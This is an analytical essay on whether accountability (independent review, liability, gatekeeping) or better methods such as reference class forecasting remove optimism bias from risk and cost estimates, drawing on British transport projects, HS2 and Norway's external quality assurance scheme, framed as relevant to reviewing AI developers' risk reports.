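# Whether accountability or better methods remove bias from risk estimates, and what this means for reviewing AI risk assessments

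## Risk estimates, bias and three forms of accountability

A risk estimate is a stated probability, cost, loss or level of danger that someone uses to decide whether an activity may go ahead. Transport authorities estimate what a railway will cost before a ministry agrees to pay for it. Banks estimate how much they could lose on their loans and trades. An AI developer may publish a risk report, which is an argument about how dangerous its models are and why the risk is acceptable. The organisation that wants to go ahead often produces the estimate itself, and such estimates tend to err in its favour. The error can last for decades after someone has worked out how to correct it.

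British government projects are a well-documented example. In *Over-optimism in government projects* (2013), the National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament, called over-optimism endemic, even though public managers had long recognised the problem and Treasury guidance already covered it. The psychologists Kahneman and Tversky had proposed a correction in *Intuitive Prediction* (1977), a report for the US defence research agency. They suggested adjusting a forecast by the record of similar cases. Almost thirty years later, in *From Nobel Prize to project management* (2006), the planning researcher Flyvbjerg reported that he had reviewed several hundred transport forecasts and found none that used this method. The first practical use he knew of dated from 2004.

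Governments have since adopted the method, with disputed results. *The Processes of Public Megaproject Cost Estimation* concludes, contrary to most earlier findings, that the method does not make cost estimates more accurate. *Reference class forecasting*, a review by Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, finds that use of the method has grown while questions about its validity and limits remain open. A known correction can therefore go unused, and adopting it may change nothing. One explanation is that the people who make the estimates have too little reason to get them right.

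### Bias and spread

Bias here means error that leans the same way on average across many estimates, and spread means the scatter of single errors around their average. Suppose the final costs of ten invented projects differed from their estimates by these percentages: −30, −25, −20, −15, −10, −5, 0, +10, +25 and +70. The errors add up to zero, so the estimator has no bias. But the average miss, ignoring its direction, is 21 per cent, and one client paid 70 per cent more than planned.

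Adding 30 points to every error gives 0, 5, 10, 15, 20, 25, 30, 40, 55 and 100. The spread is unchanged, but the average error is now 30 per cent and no project came in under its estimate. An overrun of 25 per cent appears in both lists, so nobody can tell from one such project whether the estimator is biased, and they would need to see many estimates to find out.

Real records can resemble the unbiased list. Eliasson (2024), in *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects*, compared the final costs of 276 Swedish transport projects with the estimates at the government's go-ahead decision. The average overrun was 4 per cent and the standard deviation, a common measure of spread, was 22 per cent. Eliasson also works for the Swedish Transport Administration, which plans and builds these projects. The average is the figure to watch, because accountability should not be expected to reduce the spread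 much when some of it comes from soil conditions, strikes and weather.

### How reference class forecasting works

Planners usually estimate from the inside, by breaking the job into parts, costing each part and adding an allowance for trouble. *Updating the evidence behind the optimism bias uplifts for transport appraisals*, published by the British government, states that this allowance is often a flat 10 per cent, chosen more or less arbitrarily. Kahneman and Tversky explained that such estimates tend to be too low because planners discount each unlikely mishap, even though the chance that at least one will happen may be large. If ten independent mishaps each have a 10 per cent chance of happening, the chance of at least one is 65 per cent.

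Reference class forecasting skips the list of mishaps and corrects the estimate by the recorded errors of similar past projects. The forecaster begins by choosing the class, which must be broad enough for statistics and narrow enough for a fair comparison. Suppose it consists of the ten projects in the biased list above. The forecaster sorts their overruns from smallest to largest and looks for the uplift, or percentage addition, that would have covered a given share of them:

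- Five of the ten overran by 20 per cent or less. An uplift of 20 per cent therefore gives the P50, the figure that the outcome should stay within 50 times out of 100.
- Eight of the ten overran by 40 per cent or less, so the P80 uplift is 40 per cent.

A new project with a £100 million estimate would get a budget of £120 million at P50 or £140 million at P80. The customary 10 per cent addition would have been enough for three projects out of ten. Other levels, such as P70 and P85, differ only in the share of outcomes they should cover.

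The average overrun in this class is 30 per cent, well above the P50, because the one project that doubled in cost pulls it up. *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun* (Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues, 2018) reports that infrastructure costs typically have a long upper tail like this. According to the paper, a funder with many projects can budget at the average because lower costs on some offset higher costs on others, while a client with a single large project usually wants the P80. Costs should still exceed a P80 budget one time in five, as they would here for the projects that overran by 55 and 100 per cent, so one such overrun is no evidence that the forecast was bad.

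What remains is to compare the new project with its class and adjust if it differs. Kahneman and Tversky had a rule for this. Start from the class average and move towards the expert's own guess, but only in proportion to how well such guesses have predicted outcomes:

corrected estimate = class average + ρ × (expert's guess − class average)

Here ρ is the correlation between past guesses and outcomes. In Kahneman and Tversky's example, a publisher expects a book to sell 12,000 copies when similar books average 4,000. The publisher would correctly rank 80 per cent of pairs of manuscripts by sales, which gives a rough ρ of 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6, so the corrected estimate is 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000 = 8,800. If guesses have no predictive value, ρ is 0 and the estimate is the class average. The range shrinks far less than most people expect. Under standard assumptions, the range for a single case is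 √(1 − ρ²) times the range for the class, so at ρ = 0.4 it is still 92 per cent as wide. Kahneman and Tversky acknowledged that nobody had yet tested these procedures systematically.

The size of the uplift depends heavily on the choice of reference class. The British uplifts that Flyvbjerg describes were 15 per cent at P50 and 32 per cent at P80 for roads, against 40 and 57 per cent for rail. Guided buses were classed as roads if they ran on wheels and as rail if they ran on tracks.

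### Honest optimism and deliberate shading

Optimism bias is honest underestimation of cost, time or danger. *Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, 2005) retells Kahneman's example of a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. The members privately guessed that they needed 18 to 30 months. One of them, a curriculum expert, then estimated from memory that about 40 per cent of comparable teams had given up and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later.

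Strategic misrepresentation means deliberately skewing an estimate to win approval, money or business. In the 1980s, Martin Wachs interviewed an American transit planner who had forecast two to three thousand daily passengers for a light-rail extension. An elected county supervisor wanted twelve to fifteen thousand, the number he thought a federal grant required. When she refused to redo the forecast, he asked her superior to give the work to someone else. Flyvbjerg also reports later interviews in which British planners described knowing that a budget was too low and keeping quiet.

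Honest and deliberate underestimates can look the same, but a better method affects them differently. An honest estimator wants the right answer and so has good reason to accept an uplift. A planner who needs a low figure can follow each step of reference class forecasting and still defeat it, by arguing for a favourable reference class or claiming that this project is safer than its predecessors. The *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018) notes that planners might consider downward adjustments based on a capability assessment. The planner can also lower the base estimate. If planners know that 40 per cent will be added, they can submit a £100 million project at £71 million, and the adjusted estimate will still be about £100 million.

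Flyvbjerg concluded that better methods help a great deal where planners want accuracy, that changed incentives are essential where they do not, and that the second situation is more common. He argued partly that transport cost estimates had not improved in 70 years, and that an honest profession would have learned in that time. This argument is weaker than it looks, because learning takes feedback, and someone who forecasts the cost of a railway may wait a decade for the result. Kahneman and Tversky also found that experts share the biases of laypeople and that an intuitive error stays compelling even to people who know about it. The interviews are better evidence, though they show only that deliberate shading happens, not how much of the average error it explains. By 2006 Flyvbjerg treated the two explanations as complementary, with deliberate shading dominant where political pressure is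 high. He also expected honest forecasters to welcome the method, but the curriculum team, who had nobody to deceive, ignored the outside figures even though they had them.

### Independent review, liability and gatekeeping

Three forms of accountability matter here, and Flyvbjerg asked for all of them: scrutiny by auditors or independent analysts, professional and even criminal penalties for people who keep producing misleading forecasts, and a halt to projects with inflated benefits. Each affects an estimate in a different way.

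In an independent review, someone who gains nothing from a favourable result checks the estimate or makes a new one. The reviewer can supply missing information, such as the record of past projects that the team never looked up or a figure that a planner withheld, so in principle review can expose both honest and dishonest errors. It changes a decision only if somebody acts on the findings.

Liability is legal exposure to damages or penalties for a misleading estimate. It works through fear of loss, so the expected loss has to outweigh the gain. If a deliberately low bid wins £10 million in profit and carries a one-in-ten chance of a £20 million penalty, the expected penalty is £2 million and bidding low is still profitable. The National Audit Office found that contractual penalties for over-optimistic tenders were low compared with the potential profits. It also found that the officials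 responsible for major defence projects typically changed posts every two or three years, often long before the costs became clear. It is less clear whether liability reduces honest optimism, since people do not fear a loss they do not expect. Liability can also bias estimates upwards, because an estimator penalised only for figures that prove too low has good reason to inflate them.

Gatekeeping lets someone other than the estimator refuse approval or money on the strength of the estimate. The estimator stands to lose the project itself, which is usually a bigger threat than a fine. But the hope of approval also tempts people to skew their estimates. The county supervisor in Wachs's story wanted a forecast of fifteen thousand passengers because a federal gatekeeper wanted that many, and a gatekeeper who cannot check such numbers will tend to reward whoever inflates them most. Gatekeepers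 can also approve almost everything. Swedish transport projects must pass three government decisions before construction, yet Eliasson reports that each revision of the national plan usually drops fewer than a handful of them, and often none. The National Audit Office's *Government's mega-projects need stronger governance* still urges the British Treasury to improve its approval process, so that ministers have robust assurance about cost and feasibility before they commit.

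### The claim and what would count against it

The claim under test is that one or more of these forms of accountability determines whether bias goes away, and that better methods alone do not remove it. If so, bias should persist where nobody checks, penalises or refuses, however good the available methods, and should shrink once somebody does, even if the methods do not change.

Evidence that accuracy improved without accountability would count against the claim. Weather forecasting may be an example. Kahneman and Tversky noted that temperatures fell within forecasters' ranges about as often as the forecasters said they would, and they credited repetition and quick feedback. Evidence that bias persisted despite accountability would also count against the claim. In the same report, they wrote that people often underestimate time and cost even when they are penalised for it, but they gave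 no figures, so this evidence is only suggestive.

The claim can't be tested if people decide after each failure that the review was never really independent or the gatekeeper never really in charge. Anyone testing it therefore has to establish, before looking at the outcome, who pays the reviewer, who benefits from a good result, whether a court or regulator can impose a loss, and whether the gatekeeper has the legal power to refuse. In a weaker version of the claim, accountability is necessary but not sufficient. Flyvbjerg's view was close to this, since he thought auditors would themselves need reference class forecasting to do their job.

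### Why before-and-after comparisons mislead

Most of the evidence on reforms compares estimates made before a change with estimates made after it. *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, a comparison of 107 major projects, reports that the average overrun in Britain fell from 38 per cent to 5 per cent after reference class forecasting was introduced. The Treasury had also indicated to departments that funding for large projects would depend on valid corrections for optimism. Because the method and the funding condition came in together, a comparison over time cannot separate their effects.

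The starting point for the measurement matters just as much. In Eliasson's Swedish data, cost estimates rose by almost 60 per cent on average between a project's first appearance in the national plan and the point where it was ready to start, but only by the 4 per cent already mentioned between the go-ahead and completion. Measuring from the later estimate can therefore remove most of the reported overrun without making any estimate more accurate. Flyvbjerg and colleagues measure from the formal decision to build because they want to know whether decision makers had sound information, but they concede that the real decision often comes much earlier.

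Leaving out failed or badly run projects can also make past results look better than they were. A table of finished curricula would show completion times of seven to ten years and omit the 40 per cent of teams that never finished. Flyvbjerg and colleagues also suspect that managers of the worst projects are the least willing to share their figures, which would make recorded overruns too small.

Selection can also have the opposite effect and make unbiased estimates look biased. If all ten projects on the earlier unbiased list really cost the same, a government with money for five will pick the five that look cheapest. These have the lowest estimates relative to their true cost, with errors of +70, +25, +10, 0 and −5. Their average overrun is 20 per cent, although the estimator had no bias and nobody lied. Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, proved this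 in general form and simulated it on 461 candidate projects for a Swedish investment plan, choosing the 100 with the best estimated ratio of benefit to cost. When the random error in the estimates had a standard deviation of 30 per cent, the chosen projects overran by about 15 per cent on average. When it was 50 per cent, they overran by about 30 per cent. Eliasson and Fosgerau concluded that overruns among built projects cannot prove that planners deceive, though they did not deny that deception happens.

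Eliasson and Fosgerau used the same mathematics to show that a stricter approval threshold increases the apparent bias among the projects that pass, even when the quality of the estimates stays the same. This complicates the study of gatekeepers, because a stricter gatekeeper could choose better projects and still have a worse record of overruns.

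## British transport projects: a correction the Treasury made compulsory

In 2003 the British Treasury told other parts of government to correct their cost estimates using the record of past projects. Researchers had already measured how inaccurate transport cost estimates were. *Survival of the Un-fittest* (Flyvbjerg, 2013) reports that nine out of ten of 258 projects in 20 countries cost more than planned. Adjusted for inflation and measured from the decision to build, the average overrun was 44.7 per cent for railways, 33.8 per cent for bridges and tunnels, and 20.4 per cent for roads. Estimates did not improve over the 70 years the data cover.

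Flyvbjerg argued that poor data and crude models could not explain this. Errors from those sources should scatter around zero and shrink as techniques improve, and cost errors did neither. Only road traffic forecasts fitted the technical explanation. Traffic averaged 9.5 per cent above forecast, and about as many forecasts were too high as too low. Rail passenger numbers averaged 51.4 per cent below forecast. Technique alone does not easily explain why the rail forecasts were so much worse, though demand for a city's first metro is arguably harder to predict than traffic on a widened road.

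### The dispute over baselines and causes

Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui, two construction researchers in Australia, attacked this work in 2018. Forster (2018) reported their case and Flyvbjerg's first reply in *Academics clash on causes of transport cost overruns*. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui argued that overruns measured from a government's decision to build are inflated and hard to compare, because no standard sets how detailed an estimate must be at that point. They called the 258 projects unrepresentative and pointed to an analysis of 836 Australian projects, of which 66 per cent finished on or under budget. In their view, costs rise mostly because the project changes between first plan and completion, rather than through error or lying.

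Flyvbjerg and colleagues answered that an estimate made when contracts are signed is the right baseline for judging contractors, but comes too late to have informed the decision to build. That seems correct, and the decision to build is the one that matters here. Their answer about the sample is weaker. They had conceded from the start that it was unrepresentative, and outsiders cannot easily check their view that the missing projects were worse, because the data are not public. The Australian figure doesn't settle the matter either, because it counts overruns without measuring their size, and the average overrun can be large if a third of projects go badly over budget.

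Flyvbjerg accepted that projects grow and change, but he argued that we still need to explain why planners underestimate these changes in project after project. Pointing out this pattern only restates that the estimates are biased, without showing whether the planners were honest. It also doesn't address the selection effect that Eliasson and Fosgerau demonstrated.

### What the Treasury required

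The Treasury's evidence came from a review by the engineering consultancy Mott MacDonald (2002) of 50 large public procurements from the previous 20 years. The projects' capital costs had exceeded the estimates by 38 per cent on average. In the 2003 edition of the Green Book, its manual for appraising spending proposals, the Treasury therefore told officials to explicitly adjust costs, durations and benefits, using data from similar past projects. Its *Supplementary Green Book Guidance* gave default percentages from the Mott MacDonald study for anyone without better evidence. According to *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, the rule covered Treasury projects above £40 million and transport projects above £5 million.

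The Department for Transport hired Flyvbjerg and the consultancy COWI to work out its own uplifts, for costs only. They used data from 172 roads, 46 railways and 34 bridges and tunnels. Most of the roads were British, but *Updating the evidence behind the optimism bias uplifts for transport appraisals* shows that only three of the railways and four of the bridges and tunnels were. For a bridge or tunnel, the uplift was 23 per cent at P50 and 55 per cent at P80.

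According to Flyvbjerg, local authorities applying to the department or the Treasury for transport money had to take these uplifts into account from August 2004. The department decided whether to approve a project when it received the business case, so a council that ignored the rule risked losing the project. Forster adds that the government made councils bear more of the risk of overruns on the local projects they promoted. Councils therefore got the method, the requirement to use it and a larger share of any loss at roughly the same time.

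In the first recorded use of the new rail uplifts, an outside reviewer applied them to challenge a promoter's estimate. The promoter, a company owned by Edinburgh's council, had put the base cost of a second tram line at £255 million and added 25 per cent for contingencies and optimism, for a total of about £320 million. A committee of the Scottish Parliament hired the engineering firm Ove Arup to review the figures. Using the uplifts, Arup arrived at £357 million at P50 and £400 million at P80. The guidance allowed a lower uplift where a promoter had strong evidence of better risk management, but Arup thought the case for one was weak. The uplifts were only two months old, so the promoter may not have had them when it costed the line.

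### The same method as professional advice

In April 2005 the American Planning Association, the professional body for US planners, recommended reference class forecasting too. It encouraged members to use the method alongside traditional ones and warned them never to rely on engineering estimates alone. But it had no construction money to withhold, and the practice did not catch on. US projects kept using Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws costs at random from assumed ranges to produce a distribution of total costs.

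The contrast supports the view that people use a method when a funder demands it but not when it is only advised. But weak incentives may not be the only reason a method goes unused. The US Department of Transportation also had a good reason to wait. *Curbing cost overruns* reports that the department said in 2020 that there was very little information on how well the method worked, and that it would consider new methods once someone had validated them.

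American planners were also accountable. A project with federal money and an expected cost of at least $100 million needs a financial plan, which federal authorities must approve before they release construction funds. For the plans in the study, the sponsor's chief executive certified that the contents were correct to the best of their knowledge. Both countries required official approval, but only Britain required reference class forecasting.

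### Thirty-nine British projects and 68 American ones

Jung Eun Park's *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* compares the results of British and American transport projects that cost more than $100 million, were approved after 2003 and finished before 2019. British budgets aimed at P50 and American ones at P70, so Park also recalculated the British figures using P70 budgets.

| Sample | Budget level | Projects | Average overrun | Median overrun | Standard deviation | Within budget |
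|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | P50 | 39 | 5.3% | −4.8% | 39.7 points | 62% |
| UK, recalculated | P70 | 39 | −4.7% | −13.8% | 35.8 points | not reported |
| US | P70 | 68 | 7.7% | 0.0% | 27.2 points | 53% |

More than half of British projects stayed within budget, beating the 50 per cent target, while American projects fell well short of their 70 per cent target. Park concluded that the method had worked as intended, citing the fall in the average British overrun from 38 per cent to 5 per cent.

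The 38 per cent is a poor starting point because it is the average for Mott MacDonald's 50 procurements of all kinds. Park used it for lack of earlier transport data, since British agencies keep records for only about six years. Of the 39 later projects, 35 were roads, which had the smallest overruns in Flyvbjerg's data, so his figure of 20.4 per cent for roads would be a fairer starting point. A project that costs 20.4 per cent more than its original estimate will cost only 4.7 per cent more than a budget that includes the 15 per cent P50 road uplift (1.204 ÷ 1.15 = 1.047), and 4.7 per cent is also the overrun Park found for British road projects.

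A match this close must be partly luck, and planners did not necessarily all add exactly 15 per cent. But the arithmetic shows that the uplift could have produced the whole improvement without anyone estimating better. If it did, planners had not cut their original estimates to cancel it.

Overruns varied so widely across the 39 projects that they give only a rough estimate of the British average. The standard deviation is almost 40 percentage points, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the average runs from about −8 to 18 per cent. That excludes 38 per cent but only just excludes 20 per cent. One project cost 176 per cent more than its budget and another 58 per cent less. The correction was not meant to reduce this spread, and there is no sign that it did.

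The comparison with American projects is weaker evidence for the method than the percentages within budget suggest. American projects overran by less than 8 per cent on average without the method, and their results varied less. The British advantage is statistically significant only after the recalculation to P70 (p = 0.03), and for roads alone it falls short of the usual threshold (p = 0.09). The advantage also depends on British budgets having been set at P50. Flyvbjerg wrote in 2006 that the department typically wanted P80 for large local projects. If some of the 39 projects had P80 budgets, a 62 per cent rate of finishing within budget would be less of a success.

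Park left out projects that governments cancelled or had not finished, and acknowledged that these included many of the worst. The figures also start only when the design was complete, so they miss much of the cost increase, which happens earlier.

The older data include more direct evidence on accountability. Of Mott MacDonald's 50 projects, the 11 that were privately financed overran by 1 per cent on average, and the 39 conventional ones by 47 per cent. None of them used reference class forecasting. Mott MacDonald attributed the smaller overruns to the transfer of risk to the private sector and the diligence needed for such deals. We would expect this difference if the accountability claim were right, but 11 projects are few, and Park's eight privately financed projects overran by 9 per cent, more than Park's conventional ones.

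### English roads after 2007

A larger set of public data suggests a different date for the change. Chapman's *Project delivery performance* (2024) covers major English road schemes that opened between 2001 and 2016. The median scheme was 11.5 per cent over budget among the 78 that started construction by 2007, and 6 per cent under budget among the 38 that started later. The share that finished within budget rose from 28 to 74 per cent, and the standard deviation of overruns fell from 33 to 15 percentage points.

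Chapman linked the change to 2007, when the National Audit Office, a parliamentary committee and a review for the transport secretary criticised the agency that built the roads. Between 2005 and 2007 the department and the agency had begun to require independent review of larger schemes and a new appraisal whenever a scheme's cost rose. They also adopted more realistic assumptions about construction inflation, which the parliamentary committee blamed for 45 per cent of the variation in cost. Chapman wrote that the case that the 2003 Green Book directly caused the change "seems weak".

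Chapman's comparison is better evidence for review and gatekeeping than Park's, but it doesn't rule out the uplifts as an explanation. Its earlier group includes schemes approved both before and after the 2004 rule, so it cannot isolate the rule's effect. The new inflation assumptions were also an improvement in method. The financial crisis happened at the same time, and Chapman could not determine how much it affected costs.

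The later estimates were also biased, but in the opposite direction. Schemes that started after 2007 came in 10.7 per cent under budget on average, and the results varied little enough that chance is an unlikely explanation. A finance ministry may prefer overestimates to underestimates, but overestimates tie up money that other projects could use. When Flyvbjerg introduced the uplifts, he also warned that contractors and managers may spend a reserve simply because it exists.

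The department applied its uplifts only to costs, so benefits offer a useful comparison. Chapman found that two-thirds of the schemes returned less benefit per pound spent than forecast. The median forecast was £4.30 per pound, and the median result was £2.90. The gap was no smaller for schemes that opened after 2008, even though their costs had come under control. The same gatekeeper approved both forecasts, but only the cost forecasts, which had a compulsory correction, improved. That would suggest that a gatekeeper needs a method as well as the power to refuse. However, in the department's own data, the average benefit shortfall on 219 British road projects was only 1 per cent, which complicates this conclusion.

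### Whether the method can correct deliberate misstatement

Kahneman and Flyvbjerg disagreed about why the uplifts should work. In *Top-Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management*, Flyvbjerg (2021) recounts that the argument began in 2003, when the *Harvard Business Review* asked him to comment on an article by Kahneman and Dan Lovallo about optimism in business. He wrote that they underrated the deliberate "cooking" of forecasts. They replied that he was wrong to assume experts would learn from decades of mistakes. Kahneman later asked to meet officials who dealt with pressure to cook forecasts, and interviewed planners in the New York region. The two eventually agreed that both optimism and deliberate distortion bias forecasts.

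Flyvbjerg and Kahneman still disagreed about how well the method would work where planners misstate costs on purpose. Flyvbjerg expected little from it. A consultant told him that an engineer, asked why cost estimates were always too low, had answered that "if we gave the true expected outcome costs nothing would be built". Kahneman told Park in 2015 that the method should reduce deliberate bias too, since it replaces the planner's judgement with past results, provided that independent agencies carried out the check.

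That condition removes most of the disagreement. Both men thought an uplift could correct a dishonest figure if someone other than its author applied it. Flyvbjerg doubted that this would happen without accountability, and Kahneman's condition is a form of accountability. The British results fit both views equally well, because the Treasury supplied the method and the outside pressure together, though Park read them as support for Kahneman. Separating the two views would require studying planners who had to use the method but whose figures nobody checked.

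### The updated uplifts

In 2020 the Department for Transport received new evidence for its uplifts from Oxford Global Projects, a consultancy that Chapman says Flyvbjerg owns. The data now covered 977 roads, 355 railways and 117 bridges and tunnels. Average overruns from the final business case were 22 per cent for roads, 30 per cent for rail and 28 per cent for bridges and tunnels. The 18 British railways averaged 39 per cent and the six British bridges and tunnels averaged 60 per cent, so the good results on roads may not extend to other projects.

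The department had the work reviewed. *Peer Review Optimism Bias Research* (De Reyck, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2021) compared the new averages with the uplifts then in force, which at the final stage were only 3 per cent for roads, 4 per cent for rail and 6 per cent for bridges and tunnels. Much of the difference is probably because the existing uplifts applied to estimates that already included an allowance for risk, while the consultants measured overruns from estimates without one.

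De Reyck and colleagues found the analysis rigorous on the whole, though the data were confidential and they could not reproduce it. Extreme overruns are part of the risk, so they objected that the consultants had dropped the most extreme 5 per cent of projects at each end before taking averages. They also recommended comparing the forecasts made since 2004 with the projects' final costs, which still had not been done after the uplifts had been compulsory for 17 years.

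### High Speed 2

High Speed 2 (HS2), the biggest British rail project, is not in Park's sample because it is unfinished. It is a new line from London to Birmingham that was also meant to continue north. The Public Accounts Committee's *Delivering HS2 and Euston* (2026) puts its construction cost at up to £102.7 billion, whereas all 107 projects in Park's study were worth about $91 billion in total, and the largest cost $5 billion. By March 2026 the government had spent £46.8 billion on HS2, some of it on the northern leg that it later cancelled. The committee, which examines public spending for Parliament, expects completion between 2040 and 2043, three to 13 years later than earlier estimates. In 2024 it had called what remained of the project very poor value for money. The cost may still change. Civil Service World's *DfT still faces ‘high level of uncertainty’ over HS2 costs, watchdog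 warns* (2026) reports the National Audit Office's view that running slower trains may save less than ministers think.

HS2 is a single project, however large, and cannot show that British estimates are still biased. But an average overrun of 5 per cent offers little reassurance when it leaves out a project bigger than all the others combined. HS2 also raises doubt about whether the government can be relied on to refuse its own projects. A ministry loses little by refusing a council's tram, but the government both sponsored and funded HS2, so the people who could refuse it had their own reasons to go ahead.

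Not all reviews were public. In 2016 the Cabinet Secretary, Britain's most senior civil servant, produced reports on both phases of HS2. The Cabinet Office published them only in June 2026, with parts blacked out (*Cabinet Secretary 2016 HS2*, 2026). Parliament and outside analysts could not use them openly while the government was committing most of the money.

The government now faces similar decisions again. *Inside The Government's Plan To Restore HS2's Birmingham-Manchester Link* (Vickers, 2026) reports on plans to bring back the cancelled route to Manchester. The government has also set a £45 billion limit for Northern Powerhouse Rail, a separate programme to improve connections across northern England. Morning Star's *Northern Rail Project risks repeating costly HS2 failures, MPs warn* (2026) reports that the Public Accounts Committee sees a clear risk that the programme cannot be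 delivered for that sum, and compared the programme's development with the weak governance of HS2's early years.

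## Norwegian public projects: outside consultants re-estimate the cost

Norway has outside consultants make a second estimate of a project's cost, whereas the British Treasury told planners to add a percentage to their own estimates. The Norwegian reform came after a series of public projects went over budget in the 1980s and 1990s and the government asked a group of officials to find out why. *The Impact of External Quality Assurance of Costs Estimates on Cost Overruns* (Odeck, Welde and Volden, 2015) reports that the group looked at 11 projects and found that eight had gone over budget. In its 1999 report, the group called for standard planning procedures and cost estimation methods.

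The officials disagreed about how to enforce this. According to SKUP's *Kvalitetssikret etter alle statens regler*, an account by investigative journalists, the Ministry of Finance chaired the group, and the other members came from the ministries of transport, defence, and labour and administration. The finance ministry wanted one system of quality assurance, with two budget levels for every project, but the majority opposed this. The government introduced such a system anyway in 2000, over the objections of officials from ministries whose projects it would cover.

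### How a review works

At first, the rule applied to projects estimated to cost at least 500 million kroner (about €60 million at the time). The threshold rose to 750 million kroner in 2011. The finance ministry's current rules, *Statens prosjektmodell* (Finansdepartementet, 2025), set it at 1 billion kroner, and 300 million for digital projects.

The agency that will build the project, such as the road administration, prepares a management plan, a complete base estimate and an assessment of at least two ways to contract the work. Outside consultants check these documents, look for likely problems, produce their own cost estimate, and recommend a budget and a reserve. The Ministry of Finance selects the consultants by competition, and nobody who has already worked on a project may review it. Seven consortia hold the agreement that the ministry signed in September 2023, according to *The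 State Project Model for large investment projects*, a guide from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology. The reviewers answer to both the finance ministry and the ministry responsible for the project, which are joint clients.

The agency and the consultants both use stochastic estimation, which assigns probabilities to a range of possible costs, and they take the P50 and the P85 from that range. Parliament normally sets the budget at the P85, minus the value of cuts that the agency could make if money ran short. The agency is expected to deliver the project for the P50. Suppose the P50 for a road is 2 billion kroner, the P85 is 2.4 billion and the possible cuts are worth 100 million. Parliament would approve 2.3 billion, but the agency would need its ministry's consent to spend any of the 300 million above the P50. This is meant to stop agencies from treating that reserve as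 their own money.

*Governance regimes for large transport infrastructure investment projects*, a comparison of Norway and Sweden, describes Norway's finance ministry as a key gatekeeper. The ministry must see each proposed budget before the cabinet does, and it allows no exemptions from the cost review for projects that the rules cover. But it has no veto of its own. The cabinet and Parliament decide, and Parliament does not have to follow the consultants' advice, so Norway is a better test of independent review than of gatekeeping.

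### Roads before and after 2000

Odeck and colleagues compared 18 large road projects from before the reform with 22 from after it. They measured each project's final cost against its approved budget.

| | Before review | After review |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 18 | 22 |
| Average deviation from budget | +13.0% | −10.8% |
| Median deviation | +6.5% | −10.8% |
| Standard deviation | 21.5 points | 17.2 points |
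| Largest overrun | 70.5% | 19.6% |
| Share over budget | 72% | 27% |

The change in the average is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001). Odeck and colleagues concluded that review had reduced overruns but had not made the road administration's estimates more accurate. The average error was almost as large as before, but in the opposite direction.

An agency that fears overruns can avoid them by asking for more money, without learning more about what a road will cost. This removes the optimism from its estimates but doesn't reduce the spread of their errors, so they are no better at showing which roads will turn out expensive.

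The two averages, 13 and 11 per cent, don't measure the spread of the errors. The standard deviation fell somewhat. Combined with the average error, it gives a typical miss (the root mean square error) of about 25 per cent before the reform and 20 per cent after it. That would be a modest gain in accuracy, but with so few projects the fall in spread could easily be due to chance.

Odeck and colleagues also found that final costs averaged 11 per cent below the road administration's estimates but only 3 per cent below the consultants', although the evidence for a real difference is fairly weak (p = 0.07). They had expected the administration to be more accurate because it had far more experience of building roads. The figures imply that the consultants' estimates were roughly 8 per cent lower than the administration's, so by then the consultants were correcting estimates that were too high.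 Odeck and colleagues suspected that the administration was inflating its estimates to avoid overruns.

### Padding or a normal reserve

The evidence for inflated estimates is flawed because Odeck and colleagues measured errors against the P85, which includes a reserve, so even a correct figure will look too high on average. If the budgets had been correct P85s, about three of the 22 later roads should have exceeded them, but six did. By that standard, the estimates were, if anything, slightly low. The consultants' lower figures were closer to the final costs, but they would probably have made worse P85 budgets because more projects would have exceeded them.

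The reserve also complicates the comparison over time. Odeck and colleagues treated the budgets from both periods as P85 figures, but the P50 and P85 budget levels became standard only with the reform. If some earlier budgets were closer to P50, part of the improvement came from setting budgets at a higher point in the range of estimated costs.

Later studies cover more projects and also compare costs with the P50, which shows bias more clearly. *Avoiding Cost Overrun Through Stochastic Cost Estimation and External Quality Assurance* (Welde and Klakegg, 2022) found that about a quarter of 96 government projects went over budget. *State of Norwegian Projects* (Klakegg, 2025) gives further results for 94 projects. The newest figures, in *Nytt fra Concept-programmet* (Volden, 2025), cover 111 finished projects. Volden leads Concept, the research programme that tracks the scheme.

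| Projects | Average against P50 | Share over P50 | Average against Parliament's budget | Share over Parliament's budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected if estimates are correct | close to 0 | 50% | below 0 | slightly above 15% |
| 22 roads (Odeck and colleagues) | not reported | not reported | −10.8% | 27% |
| 94 projects (Klakegg) | +4.4% | 59% | −4.8% | 26% |
| 111 projects (Volden) | not reported | 58% | −5% | 27% |

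These results do not suggest that Norwegian agencies generally pad their estimates. More than half of the projects cost more than the P50, and the average overrun against it was 4.4 per cent. The road administration may have been unusually cautious, or the comparison with the P85 may have made it look that way.

The upper end of the range seems to be less reliable than the middle. Projects exceed Parliament's budget almost twice as often as they would if it were a true P85. The deduction for possible cuts explains some of this, but estimators probably also underestimate how much costs can vary. *External quality assurance of defence investment projects*, by the Norwegian defence research institute (FFI), supports this second explanation. It examined reviews from 2019 to 2025 and found that outside reviewers consistently judged uncertainty to be greater than the project teams did. FFI describes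 the reviewers as more conservative, but given how often projects exceed their budgets, the reviewers' judgments may be more accurate.

Volden considers cost control reasonably good but reports that results are getting worse. Odeck and colleagues mention an early count in which 32 of 40 projects (80 per cent) stayed within Parliament's budget. The share among the 111 projects is 73 per cent. If the decline is real, it happened while outside review was compulsory.

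Most of the evidence on this system of independent review comes from people whose research programme, Concept, depends on funding from the Ministry of Finance, which also runs the system. Concept financed the road study and employs several of the researchers cited here. They have nevertheless published unflattering results, including the claim that agencies overestimate.

### A new estimation method

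The reform changed how costs were estimated as well as who checked the estimates. Klakegg says that the road administration began to use stochastic estimation in the mid-1990s and that the review scheme later helped to promote it. Welde and Klakegg credit both the better methods and the outside scrutiny. As in Britain, the effects of method and accountability are hard to separate.

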